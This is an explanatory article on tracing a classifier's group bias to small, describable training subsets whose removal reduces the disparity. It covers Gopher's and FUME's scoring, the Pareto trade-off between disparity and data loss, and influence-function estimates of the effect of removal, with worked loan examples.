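# Explaining a classifier's group bias by finding small training subsets whose removal reduces the disparity

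## What does it mean to explain a classifier's bias by its training data?

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as good and bad credit risks. A developer makes one by running a learning algorithm on training data, a table in which each row lists a person's attributes and a label, which is the recorded outcome for that person. The algorithm adjusts the classifier until its predictions fit the labels reasonably well. The developer then tests the classifier on held-out data, which are labelled rows that weren't used in training. If its predictions on these rows favour one group over another, such as men over women or older borrowers over younger ones, the classifier shows a disparity between the groups.

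Such a disparity often comes from the training data. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, count bias in the data, as distinct from bias in the training procedure, among the primary causes of biased models. Explaining a classifier's bias by its training data means finding rows whose removal would have led the same algorithm to produce a less biased classifier. Two systems do this for rows that share a short description, such as "women aged 45 or over". Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) introduced Gopher in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*. It handles models such as logistic regression and small neural networks. Surve and Pradhan (2025) introduced FUME in *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* and demonstrated it on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

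### Measuring the gap

A sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age splits the held-out people into a privileged group and a protected group, the latter being the one that the classifier disadvantages or may disadvantage. Write $G=1$ for the privileged group and $G=0$ for the protected one, $\hat{Y}=1$ for a favourable prediction and $Y=1$ for a favourable label. Fairness measures differ in which people they compare, so they can disagree about the same classifier. Take 200 held-out loan applicants:

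| Group | Repaid | Approved among these | Defaulted | Approved among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged (100) | 60 | 48 | 40 | 12 |
| Protected (100) | 50 | 35 | 50 | 5 |

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable predictions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=0)$$

The classifier approves 60 of the 100 privileged applicants and 40 of the 100 protected ones, which makes a gap of 20 percentage points. Who actually repaid does not matter here. It does for equal opportunity, which compares only people with a favourable label and requires the same true positive rate in both groups:

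$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=0)$$

Among those who repaid, the rates are 48/60 = 80% and 35/50 = 70%, a gap of 10 points. Equalized odds extends the requirement to the people who defaulted, so that the false positive rates must match as well:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=0), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The false positive rates are 12/40 = 30% and 5/50 = 10%, so this classifier has one gap of 10 points and another of 20. A tutorial for AIF 360, a software toolkit for detecting and reducing bias, turns the pair into a single figure by averaging, which would give 15 points. Predictive parity runs the other way, from prediction to outcome, and requires that a favourable prediction be right equally often in both groups:

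$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=1) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=0)$$

Of the approved applicants, 48/60 = 80% of the privileged group and 35/40 = 87.5% of the protected group repaid. Pradhan and colleagues subtract the protected group's rate from the privileged group's, which here gives −7.5 percentage points. They count only a positive result as bias, so the classifier satisfies predictive parity by their definition. Surve and Pradhan use the absolute size of the difference and count any nonzero value as a violation, so the classifier violates predictive parity by their definition.

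### Three explanations of one classifier

Pradhan and colleagues illustrate the choice of explanation with a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. A developer notices that it predicts an income below that threshold for a 34-year-old unmarried woman with a bachelor's degree. The developer investigates further and finds that the classifier violates statistical parity between women and men.

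She might begin with LIME or SHAP, two software packages that score each attribute by its weight in a prediction. In the example, she learns that the woman's gender and unmarried status counted most, but not how the model came to rely on them.

The developer can instead ask for the individual training rows that most influenced the result. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames the question as how a prediction would change if a particular training example were different or absent. For the income classifier, the list might include a never-married man of 39 with a bachelor's degree and a married woman of 37 with a master's, both recorded as earning 50,000 dollars or less. The developer can check each record for a wrong label. But if the list has hundreds of rows, she has to work out for herself what they have in common.

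Gopher returns a description instead. One of its patterns for this classifier describes husbands who work for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week, a group whose recorded incomes Pradhan and colleagues believe to be household incomes. The developer now knows which part of the data to inspect and has the start of a hypothesis about what happened there. According to the overview *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), example-based methods mostly explain individual predictions, while feature-based methods mostly explain a model as a whole. A described group of training rows doesn't fit this division, because it consists of examples but explains the whole model's behaviour.

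Surve and Pradhan acknowledge that faulty or influential rows need not share any simple set of attributes. They justify searching for coherent groups by citing earlier research in which data errors affected certain groups more than others. When the troublesome rows don't share such attributes, a list of individual rows would serve the developer better than a description of a group.

A feature ranking cannot show which training rows led to a classifier's bias, because it is calculated from the finished model and the cases the model scores. Deleting the top feature may not remove the bias either, since other attributes can carry much of the same information. In *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019), a logistic regression on the Adult income data gave only three of 14 attributes a larger weight than gender, yet removing gender and retraining did not eliminate the bias. *A Rank Graduation metric for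 Algorithmic fairness* (2026) presents a formal test that removes a feature, measures the remaining gap between groups, and then shuffles the group labels many times to see whether a gap of that size could arise by chance. The test's stated aim is to detect an association between the feature and the gap, not to show that the feature causes it.

Some methods return a group of people without identifying which training data caused the bias. Chang and colleagues look for subgroups in which one feature matters much more, or much less, than in the data as a whole. In their motivating example, a minority's bright students go into mathematics while the majority's go into finance, so a classifier that selects finance students misses the minority's best. In criminal records from Florida, they found that the number of prior offences affected predictions more for a subgroup of about 9% of the training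 set, largely Native American and African American men. The method selects subgroups by this difference in feature importance, without considering how much disparity would remain if their rows were removed. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) draws a related distinction between DivExplorer, which finds regions where a measure such as the false positive rate departs from its overall value, and FairDebugger, which finds training data responsible for a random forest's unfair outcomes. The distinction matters because the people a classifier treats badly may be entirely different from the people whose training rows caused that treatment.

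Identifying groups from the model's own structure does not work well either. Surve and Pradhan consider a random forest that is 10% more likely to rate people aged 45 and over as good credit risks than younger people. A data scientist could search the trees for paths that include youth as a condition and end in "bad risk". In their example, one tree yields such a path, a second yields two that cannot be merged, and a third has none in its first five levels. Paths from different trees may overlap, but the overlap does not necessarily lead to the unfavourable prediction.

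### The removal counterfactual

Gopher and FUME therefore test the data directly. The question is how large the gap would be if the developer had trained the model without these rows. To find out exactly, she deletes the rows, retrains on the remaining data with the same algorithm and settings, and measures the gap again on the same held-out people. The same question can be asked about any measure of a model's behaviour. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses the model's error on held-out data as its example. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses the change after retraining without a subset as the "ground truth" that methods needing less computation try to approximate.

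Here, "counterfactual" refers only to a comparison between a model trained with a group and one trained without it. *GUDA* (2026), which applies group removal to image-generating models, makes explicit that this comparison implies nothing about what would have happened to any individual in a causal model of the world. The terms "root cause" and "causal responsibility" in Pradhan and colleagues can be read the same way. Deleting the rows causes the classifier to change, but this doesn't explain how the rows came to contain the values they do.

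For example, a lender might train a simple algorithm on 20 past loans. The algorithm groups borrowers by age and housing, and approves a future applicant only if more than half of the past borrowers in the same group repaid.

| Past borrowers | Repaid | Defaulted | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or over, homeowner | 5 | 1 | approve |
| 45 or over, renter | 1 | 3 | refuse |
| Under 45, homeowner | 2 | 3 | refuse |
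| Under 45, renter | 1 | 4 | refuse |

The held-out data contain ten older applicants, six of them homeowners, and ten younger ones, five of them homeowners. The classifier approves six of the older applicants and none of the younger, a statistical parity gap of 60 percentage points. Deleting two of the three younger homeowners who defaulted from the training data leaves two repayments and one default in that group. The rule for younger homeowners then changes to "approve", five younger applicants get loans, and the gap falls to 10 points. Removing a tenth of the training data therefore removes five sixths of the disparity. Gopher's formal score for this share is called responsibility. If both deleted borrowers had taken out loans for repairs, and no other younger homeowner had, then "under 45, homeowner, loan for repairs" would describe exactly those two.

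Deleting two of the younger renters who defaulted instead leaves one repayment and two defaults for that type, so the gap stays at 60 points, even though these rows also show young people with bad outcomes. Deleting either of the two influential homeowners alone leaves a tie at two against two, which doesn't change the gap either. Deleting both has a large effect, so adding up scores for single rows can mislead. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out that such sums ignore interactions between training examples. If the lender deletes four of the five older homeowners who repaid, the gap vanishes because the classifier then refuses everybody, so a smaller gap does not always mean a better classifier.

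The toy example also shows that a feature ranking cannot distinguish a bias that depends on two training rows from one that thirty rows support. Suppose the data had contained thirty younger homeowners who defaulted and none who repaid. The algorithm would have produced the same four rules, and a ranking computed from those rules and the same applicants would have been identical, but deleting two of the thirty rows would not have changed the rules or the bias.

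### The recurring datasets

Researchers have tried removal on a handful of public datasets, some with known faults that affect how far the results can be trusted.

The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 people by 20 attributes, and the task is to predict whether each person is a good or bad credit risk. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) traces the data to loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. The label records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. The sensitive attribute is age, with younger people as the protected group.

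The Adult dataset comes from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey and describes about 48,000 people. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the sensitive attribute is sex.

The stop-question-frisk data (SQF) describe about 72,500 people whom New York police officers stopped and questioned. The task is to predict whether the officers also frisked the person. The favourable outcome is "not frisked", and the sensitive attribute is race.

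ACS Income is a modern counterpart to Adult. Ding, Hardt and colleagues built the task from the American Community Survey in *Retiring Adult* (2021). They kept Adult's $50,000 income threshold and included only people over 16 who had worked and earned at least $100. Surve and Pradhan use the 2015 California records, which cover about 140,000 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) dataset covers about 11,000 people. The task is to predict high use of medical care, with race as the sensitive attribute. The AIF 360 tutorial defines high use as at least ten medical visits and hospital nights combined, and compares non-Hispanic white people with everyone else. High use is the favourable label, which makes sense because the tutorial imagines using the predictions to choose patients for extra care.

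Surve and Pradhan report the make-up of the versions they used. The base rate is the proportion of favourable labels within a group.

| Dataset | People | Protected group's share | Base rate, privileged | Base rate, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 41.1% | 74.2% | 64.0% |
| Adult | 45,222 | 32.5% | 31.2% | 11.4% |
| SQF | 72,546 | 35.9% | 38.3% | 30.2% |
| ACS Income | 139,833 | 48.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% |
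| MEPS | 11,081 | 64.1% | 25.5% | 12.4% |

In all five datasets, the labels already favour the privileged group. A classifier that predicted every label in Adult correctly would satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, but would still have a statistical parity gap of about 20 percentage points.

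## How is a subset's share of the disparity weighed against its size?

In the example of the 20 past loans, deleting the loans of two younger homeowners who defaulted cut the gap from 60 percentage points to 10, while deleting those of four older homeowners who repaid closed it entirely. Ranking such subsets requires a rule for weighing the reduction in the gap against the number of loans deleted, and which subset ranks first depends on the rule.

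### Gopher's score

Let $\Delta$ be the classifier's gap on the held-out data, and $\Delta_{-S}$ the gap after the developer deletes a subset $S$ of the training data $D$ and retrains. Pradhan and colleagues call $S$ a root cause of the bias if the deletion shrinks the gap without reversing it:

$$0 \le \Delta_{-S} < \Delta$$

The responsibility of $S$ is the share of the gap that disappears, and its support is the share of the training data that it contains:

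$$R(S) = \frac{\Delta - \Delta_{-S}}{\Delta}, \qquad \mathrm{Sup}(S) = \frac{|S|}{|D|}$$

A responsibility of 1 means that the gap closes, 0 means that it stays the same, and a negative value means that it widens. Gopher ranks patterns by their interestingness, which is responsibility divided by support:

$$U(S) = \frac{R(S)}{\mathrm{Sup}(S)}$$

The two younger homeowners have a responsibility of (60 − 10)/60 = 0.83 and a support of 2/20 = 0.10, so they score 8.3. The four older homeowners have a responsibility of 1 and a support of 0.20, so they score 5. The younger homeowners are the better explanation by this measure, even though deleting them leaves a gap of 10 points.

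Size has to count because a developer can always remove a disparity by deleting enough data. Pradhan and colleagues note that a classifier with no training data guesses at random and treats both groups alike, but this explains nothing about the original bias. The whole dataset has a responsibility and a support of 1, so its interestingness is also 1. A subset that scores above 1 accounts for a larger share of the disparity than of the data. A root cause removes at most the whole disparity, so $U$ cannot exceed $1/\mathrm{Sup}$, which is 20 for a subset with 5% of the data and 2 for a subset with half of it.

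The condition that the gap must not reverse matters because a deletion that reverses it can still score highly under Gopher's formula. Surve and Pradhan tried a crude baseline on the stop-question-frisk data, deleting every row in which a member of the protected group had an unfavourable label. That removed 44.8% of the data and produced a disparity about eight times as large in the other direction. Gopher's formula, which keeps the sign of the gap, would give this deletion a responsibility of about 9 and an interestingness of about 20. The deleted subset isn't a root cause, because the gap reverses, but Pradhan and colleagues define their ranked list as the patterns with the highest interestingness, without repeating the root-cause condition. FUME's attribution compares the absolute sizes of the gaps before and after deletion, so the same deletion counts as making the disparity much worse.

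### Responsibility in database research

In database research, the field Gopher comes from, the term "responsibility" has an older and slightly different meaning. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and blame* (2004) introduced an item's degree of responsibility for an outcome, which equals $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that item. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters must switch before any single vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

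Meliou and colleagues adapted the idea to databases in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010) because a complex query can have many candidate causes, and they wanted to rank them. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) describes the database version, in which the other changes are deletions of rows. Each of the three younger homeowners who defaulted would have a responsibility of 1/2 for the 60-point gap, because deleting one of the others makes that homeowner's row decisive.

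This older score is assigned to a single row and already reflects how many other rows must be removed with it. Gopher's responsibility is assigned to a whole subset and depends only on how much the gap changes, so size is measured separately, as support. *Scorpion* (Wu and Madden, 2013) is a precedent for describing the rows by a shared property. It starts from an outlier in a query's result and finds the common properties of the input rows behind it.

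### Checking the published rankings

Pradhan and colleagues publish the support and the measured reduction in the statistical parity gap for Gopher's top three patterns on each dataset. They say that Gopher sorts its list by interestingness, but don't print the scores. Dividing one published figure by the other gives them:

| Dataset and model | Position in list | Support | Responsibility | Interestingness |
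|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | 1 | 5.00% | 55.2% | 11.04 |
| | 2 | 6.25% | 35.8% | 5.73 |
| | 3 | 5.13% | 14.8% | 2.88 |
| Adult, neural network | 1 | 7.89% | 12.00% | 1.52 |
| | 2 | 6.27% | 11.01% | 1.76 |
| | 3 | 7.39% | 6.02% | 0.81 |
| SQF, logistic regression | 1 | 16.89% | 25.6% | 1.52 |
| | 2 | 12.95% | 13.7% | 1.06 |
| | 3 | 7.04% | 8.16% | 1.16 |

On German Credit, the patterns are in the right order. The top pattern, women aged 45 or over, reaches more than half of the highest score a 5% subset could have. On Adult, the top two patterns are in the wrong order, and the last pattern scores below 1, which is worse than deleting the entire dataset. On SQF, the last two patterns are in the wrong order.

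A bigger discrepancy concerns a pattern missing from the Adult list. Pradhan and colleagues mention that deleting everyone who is married, about 47% of the data, removes the bias almost completely, and they say the pattern isn't listed because its interestingness is low. But a subset with 47% support that removes nearly all of the gap scores about 1/0.47 = 2.1, more than any of the three patterns on the list. To score below the top entry's 1.52, it would have to remove less than 72% of the gap, which is hard to reconcile with "almost completely".

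The most likely explanation is that Gopher ranks patterns using estimates of their responsibility made without retraining, while the published reductions come from retraining afterwards. Pradhan and colleagues report that the estimates fell far below the true effects for the neural network on Adult. The errors must have been uneven, because underestimating every subset by the same factor would not change the order. A difference of about 15% is enough to swap the top two patterns. For "married" to rank below all three listed patterns, Gopher must have underestimated its effect about two and a half times as badly as that of the last one. This is plausible because the estimates generally get worse as a larger share of the data is deleted, but it remains a guess without the estimated scores. If it is correct, "married" was uninteresting only because of a faulty estimate, and Gopher left out an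 explanation that scored better than the ones it returned.

An upper limit on size could also have excluded the pattern. *Generating Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging using Gopher* (Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration version in which the user sets both a lower and an upper bound on support, 5% and 15% in the paper's example. But Pradhan and colleagues mention only the lower bound of 5% for their Adult experiment, and their top SQF pattern, at 16.89%, would have exceeded a 15% limit. Gopher's rules for pruning combinations of conditions can't have excluded "married", which is a single condition.

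### Other ways to handle size

Surve and Pradhan leave size out of the score. The user of FUME chooses a range of support, and FUME ranks the subsets within it by responsibility alone. The right range depends on the purpose. They suggest that a data scientist might inspect a subset with about 40% of the data, such as the residents of one state, for systemic bias, and a subset with about 3%, such as younger divorced people, for errors in the records. Their main experiments use 5% to 15%, so one subset can be nearly three times as large as another without any penalty.

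In *Trusting Fair Data*, Duong and Conrad (2024) pursue two objectives, minimising discrimination and minimising data loss. Data loss is the fraction of rows removed, which is the support of the deleted subset. One solution dominates another if it is better on one objective and no worse on the other. The solutions that nothing dominates form the Pareto front, from which the user picks. Duong and Conrad select individual rows rather than patterns, and they measure discrimination in the labels of the remaining training data rather than in a classifier's predictions. The dominance rule also works for any list of subsets with known sizes and effects.

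The five subsets that FUME returned for a random forest on Adult can serve as a common set of candidates. Surve and Pradhan report each subset's support and how much removing it reduces the statistical parity gap. The last two columns follow from those figures.

| Subset | Support | Responsibility | Interestingness | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a bachelor's degree | 11.67% | 51.89% | 4.45 | yes |
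| Middle-aged sales workers | 6.54% | 36.43% | 5.57 | yes |
| Clerical workers | 12.33% | 35.53% | 2.88 | no |
| Middle-aged self-employed people without income | 6.01% | 34.39% | 5.72 | yes |
| People whose relationship status is "unmarried" | 10.64% | 34.37% | 3.23 | no |

FUME ranks the men with a bachelor's degree first because deleting them removes the most disparity. Gopher's score would rank the self-employed people first because deleting them removes about a third of the gap with half as many rows. The Pareto rule keeps both groups and the sales workers. It discards the clerical workers because deleting the men with a bachelor's degree removes more of the gap with less data. Likewise, it discards the unmarried people because deleting the sales workers removes more of the gap with less data. If FUME's upper limit on subset size were 10% instead of 15%, it would rank the sales workers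 first.

A user who wants a single answer from the Pareto front has to decide how much a reduction in disparity is worth. Duong and Conrad propose a weighted sum, which for a classifier's gap would be

$$\alpha \, \frac{\Delta_{-S}}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Sup}(S)$$

The subset with the lowest value ranks first. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of fairness, and $\beta$ puts the two terms on a comparable scale. If $\beta$ is the original gap, the first term uses the share of the gap that remains. With this $\beta$ and equal weights, the men with a bachelor's degree rank first at 0.30, followed by the sales workers at 0.35 and the self-employed people at 0.36. The sales workers narrowly rank first at $\alpha = 0.23$, and the self-employed people do at $\alpha = 0.2$. So any of the three subsets on the front can rank first, depending on $\alpha$, which the data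 don't determine.

The scale $\beta$ matters as much as the weight. With $\beta$ set to the original disparity and equal weights, Duong and Conrad's single-objective search kept 54% of Adult's training rows and cut the disparity in the labels from 17% to 5%. With $\beta$ just above 1, the largest possible disparity, the search kept 99% of the rows and left the disparity at 16%. On that scale, a cut of 12 percentage points could not outweigh the loss of almost half the data.

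Duong and Conrad trained four kinds of model on the reduced datasets and saw no clear trend towards fairer predictions on test data, even when removal had greatly reduced the disparity in the labels. Gopher and FUME avoid this problem by measuring the disparity in the model's predictions.

Duong and Conrad also require every group to keep at least one row, a requirement that Gopher and FUME lack. Their example has four people in three groups. The first two groups have one person each, both with a favourable label, and the third has one person with a favourable label and one without. Deleting the whole third group brings the disparity to zero, but so does deleting only its member with the unfavourable label, which leaves all three groups in the data. To enforce this requirement, they assign any subset with a missing group a discrimination score of 1.01, which is higher than any real disparity.

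In FUME's results on SQF, the top subset is "Sex = Female", with 6.51% support and a 100% reduction in the racial gap. Its interestingness is 15.4, the highest possible for its size, so it would also come first by Gopher's score. It also lies on the Pareto front. But deleting it would leave no women in the training data. A coverage rule would reject this deletion only if it covered sex, not just race.

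### Minimum size and overlap

Dividing by support can give a very small subset a high score even when removing it barely reduces the disparity. Among 1,000 training rows, a single row whose deletion removed 1.2% of the gap would score 12, higher than the best pattern Gopher found on German Credit. Gopher therefore ignores patterns below a minimum support, 5% in the published lists. Pradhan and colleagues argue that smaller patterns describe too little data to reveal a systematic problem. When they lowered the threshold to 1%, they found no small patterns that reduced bias by much, and patterns with about 27% support dominated the list.

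A ranked list can also fill up with near-copies of one subset. To prevent this, Gopher computes a containment score, the fraction of one pattern's rows that also belong to another:

$$C(\phi, \phi') = \frac{|D(\phi) \cap D(\phi')|}{|D(\phi)|}$$

Here $D(\phi)$ is the set of training rows that match pattern $\phi$. Gopher goes through the candidates from highest to lowest interestingness and skips any whose containment in a pattern already on the list exceeds a threshold. In the demonstration Zhu and colleagues describe, the user sets this threshold.

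FUME has no such filter, and its list for the medical survey data (MEPS) is repetitive as a result. Four of the five subsets consist of people with a cancer diagnosis: all of them (6.17% of the data), those without chronic bronchitis (5.86%), those without emphysema (5.81%) and those without cognitive limitations (5.36%). The subset without chronic bronchitis ranks first. Each of the other three must share at least 94% of its rows with it, because all four lie within the same 6.17% of the data. A containment threshold of 90% would remove those three and make room for other explanations.

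The order in which Gopher considers subsets matters because containment is not symmetric. If a subset with 5% of the data lies entirely inside one with 15%, only a third of the broader subset lies inside the smaller one. With a threshold of 50%, Gopher can keep both if the smaller subset comes first, but it skips the smaller one if the broader one comes first. Overlap can't explain why "married" is missing from the Adult list, because at most 17% of the married people could belong to any one of the three listed patterns.

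### What the scores leave out

None of these rules considers how well the retrained classifier predicts. Pradhan and colleagues penalise large support instead of optimising for accuracy directly, and leave the joint problem to future work. Size is a rough proxy for the loss of accuracy. Surve and Pradhan found that deleting any of FUME's top subsets with 5% to 15% support lowered accuracy by at most about 4%. Their baseline, which deletes everyone in the protected group with an unfavourable label, removed 40.34% of the Adult dataset and reduced the gap by 74.4%, but accuracy fell by almost 15%. Yet Duong and Conrad removed nearly half of the same dataset without consistently lowering their performance measure, the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a model ranks favourable cases above unfavourable ones. The loss in performance evidently depends on which rows are removed, so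 a developer has to measure it separately for each subset.

Responsibility also doesn't show the size of the original disparity. Closing half of a 2-point gap and closing half of a 20-point gap both count as 50%, although the first narrows the difference in approval rates by only one point. Each score also applies to only one fairness measure. On German Credit, Surve and Pradhan got different top subsets for different measures and found no subset that could account for the bias on all of them.

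## How can the effect of removing a subset be estimated without retraining?

Responsibility and interestingness both depend on $\Delta_{-S}$, the gap after the developer deletes a subset $S$ and retrains. Gopher and FUME compare hundreds or thousands of candidate subsets, and retraining the classifier for each would take too long. Gopher estimates the new gap from derivatives of the original model, which works for classifiers with smoothly adjustable parameters, such as logistic regression. FUME uses a random forest that stores enough information to delete training rows by rebuilding only the affected parts.

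### The influence of a single row

A logistic regression or a neural network is defined by a list of numbers, its parameters $\theta$. For each training row $z$, a loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model's prediction fits the label. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ rows:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i,\theta)$$

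At the minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so $\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) = 0$. Now suppose the developer gives one row $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves by some amount $\delta$, and the slope of the new objective must be zero there:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^*+\delta) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*+\delta) = 0$$

If $\delta$ is small, a Taylor expansion approximates each gradient by its value at $\theta^*$ plus its rate of change times $\delta$. With $H$ for the Hessian of $\mathcal{L}$, the matrix of its second derivatives at $\theta^*$, this gives

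$$\big[\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)\big] + \big[H + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell(z,\theta^*)\big]\,\delta \approx 0$$

The first term is zero. The term containing $\epsilon$ times $\delta$ is the product of two small numbers, so it can be dropped. Solving for $\delta$ gives the influence function, a tool that Cook and Weisberg developed in robust statistics around 1980:

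$$\delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

Each row has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ deletes it. The gradient describes how strongly the row pulls on the parameters and in which direction, while $H$ describes how strongly all the rows together resist changes to them. The derivation requires a twice-differentiable loss and an invertible Hessian.

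The next step is to translate the change in the parameters into a change in the gap. A gap computed from yes-or-no decisions is no use here, because it stays constant until some applicant crosses the approval threshold and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to average the predicted probabilities $p_\theta(x)$ instead of the decisions. For statistical parity, with $n_1$ privileged and $n_0$ protected people in the held-out data, the gap becomes

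$$\Delta(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{G=1} p_\theta(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{G=0} p_\theta(x)$$

For equal opportunity, the sums cover only people with a favourable label. The chain rule then gives the estimated effect of deleting row $z$:

$$\Delta_{-z} - \Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\Delta(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

Only the last factor depends on the training row, so the developer can compute the rest once and reuse it for every row.

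### A model with one parameter

To try this on the 20 past loans from the earlier example, suppose the lender replaces the simple rules with a logistic regression that has a single parameter $\theta$ and uses only age. It predicts repayment with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ for borrowers aged 45 or over and $1-\sigma(\theta)$ for younger ones. Thirteen of the loans fit the pattern that older borrowers repay and younger ones default (six older borrowers repaid and seven younger ones defaulted), and the other seven contradict it. The best fit is $\sigma(\theta^*) = 13/20 = 0.65$, or $\theta^* = 0.619$, so the gap in predicted repayment probability between older and younger applicants is $0.65 - 0.35$, or 30 percentage points.

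Consider deleting one of the 13 fitting loans. Its gradient is $-(1-0.65) = -0.35$. The second derivative of the loss is $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$ for every row, so that is also the Hessian. The estimated change in the parameter is

$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{20}\cdot\frac{-0.35}{0.2275} = -0.077$$

The gap changes by $2 \times 0.2275 = 0.455$ per unit of $\theta$, so the estimated fall is $0.455 \times 0.077 = 0.035$, or 3.5 points. Exact retraining is easy in this model because the best fit is always the share of fitting loans. After the removal, 12 of the 19 remaining loans fit, so the gap is 26.3 points, a fall of 3.7. The estimate is about 5% too low.

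To estimate the effect of deleting several rows, the simplest method is to add up their individual influences. The error grows quickly:

| Fitting loans deleted | Summed estimate of the fall in the gap | Fall after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 2 | 7.0 points | 7.8 points |
| 4 | 14.0 points | 17.5 points |
| 6 | 21.0 points | 30.0 points |

Deleting six loans closes the gap entirely, but the sum of their individual effects is only 70% of the gap. Each deletion leaves fewer rows to determine the parameter, so the next deletion moves it further. The sum leaves this out because each individual effect is calculated with the other 19 loans still in the data.

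This error also distorts Gopher's ranking score. The summed estimate gives one fitting loan and six fitting loans the same interestingness, 2.33, but their true scores are 2.46 and 3.33. Summing underrates larger subsets relative to smaller ones, which would push a broad pattern such as "married" down the list for Adult.

Because the estimate uses probabilities instead of decisions, a subset can have a large estimated effect without changing any decision. In the example, with an approval threshold of 50%, the model approves all older applicants and no younger ones, a gap of 100 points in decisions. After five deletions, the probability gap has shrunk from 30 points to 7, but the gap in decisions is still 100 points.

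### The second-order correction for groups

These errors matter less if the developer only needs to rank subsets by their effect, because summed influences can be badly wrong in size and still give the correct order. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that, across many types of groups of training points and several real datasets, the sums correlated well with the actual effects even when the absolute and relative errors were large. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that this correlation arises only under certain conditions.

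Gopher uses a correction from Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. They change the weight of all rows in the group together, adjust the weights of the remaining rows so that the total stays the same, and keep the terms in $\epsilon^2$ that the first-order derivation drops. For a group $S$ of $m$ rows, let $g_S$ be the sum of the rows' gradients and $H_S$ the average of their Hessians. The estimated parameter change after deletion is then

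$$\delta_S \approx a_S - \frac{m}{n-m}\left(I - H^{-1}H_S\right)a_S, \qquad a_S = \frac{1}{n-m}\,H^{-1}g_S$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The first part, $a_S$, is the ordinary sum divided by the number of rows that remain instead of the original number. This change raises the estimate by about 5% for a subset with 5% of the data, and by about 18% for one with 15%. In the loan example, it multiplies the estimate for six loans by 20/14, from 21 points to 30, which is exactly right. The exact match is partly luck, because the formula moves the parameter slightly too far and the straight-line approximation of the gap offsets that error.

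The second part compares the group's curvature with that of the whole dataset. It is zero in the loan example, where every row has the same curvature. If the group's curvature is above average, its rows hold the parameters in place more strongly than average rows do, so deleting them lets the parameters move further. Take a one-parameter model with squared loss and a group that has 10% of the rows and twice the average curvature. The correct answer is 1.25 times the ordinary sum. Rescaling alone gives 1.11 times, and the extra term brings it to 1.23. With 30% of the rows, the correct factor is 2.5, but the full formula gives 2.04. Basu and colleagues describe the term as capturing dependencies among the group's rows. It does so because $H_S$ multiplies $g_S$, which pairs each row's curvature with every other row's gradient.

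The coefficient of this term grows with the square of the group's share of the data, so it is negligible for a single row but can be large for half of the dataset. Basu and colleagues tested the correction on a logistic regression trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they removed 50% of the training images, the correction improved the correlation between the estimated and true effects by more than 55%.

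Two details matter when implementing the formula. Basu and colleagues add the two terms because they consider increasing the group's weight. Deletion corresponds to $\epsilon = -1$, which flips the sign of the first term but not the second. The version that Pradhan and colleagues print also lacks one division by $n-m$ in the second term. Used as printed, it would make the correction hundreds of times too large on a dataset of 1,000 rows. Their results suggest that the error is only in the printed formula.

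### How close Gopher's estimates come to retraining

Pradhan and colleagues compared three estimates with retraining on German Credit: the sum of first-order influences, the second-order group estimate, and a single step of gradient descent. They used three classifiers (a logistic regression, a support vector machine, and a neural network with one layer of ten nodes) and measured the estimates' error for statistical parity, equal opportunity, and predictive parity.

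The gradient estimate starts at the original parameters and takes one step towards a better fit on the remaining rows. Because the gradient over the full data is zero at $\theta^*$, the step reduces to

$$\delta_S \approx \frac{\eta}{n}\,g_S$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a number that the developer chooses. This is the first-order influence formula with $\eta$ in place of $H^{-1}$. In the loan example, the two agree if $\eta$ is about 4.4, while $\eta = 1$ gives less than a quarter of the right parameter change. A model with many parameters usually has no single value of $\eta$ that suits them all.

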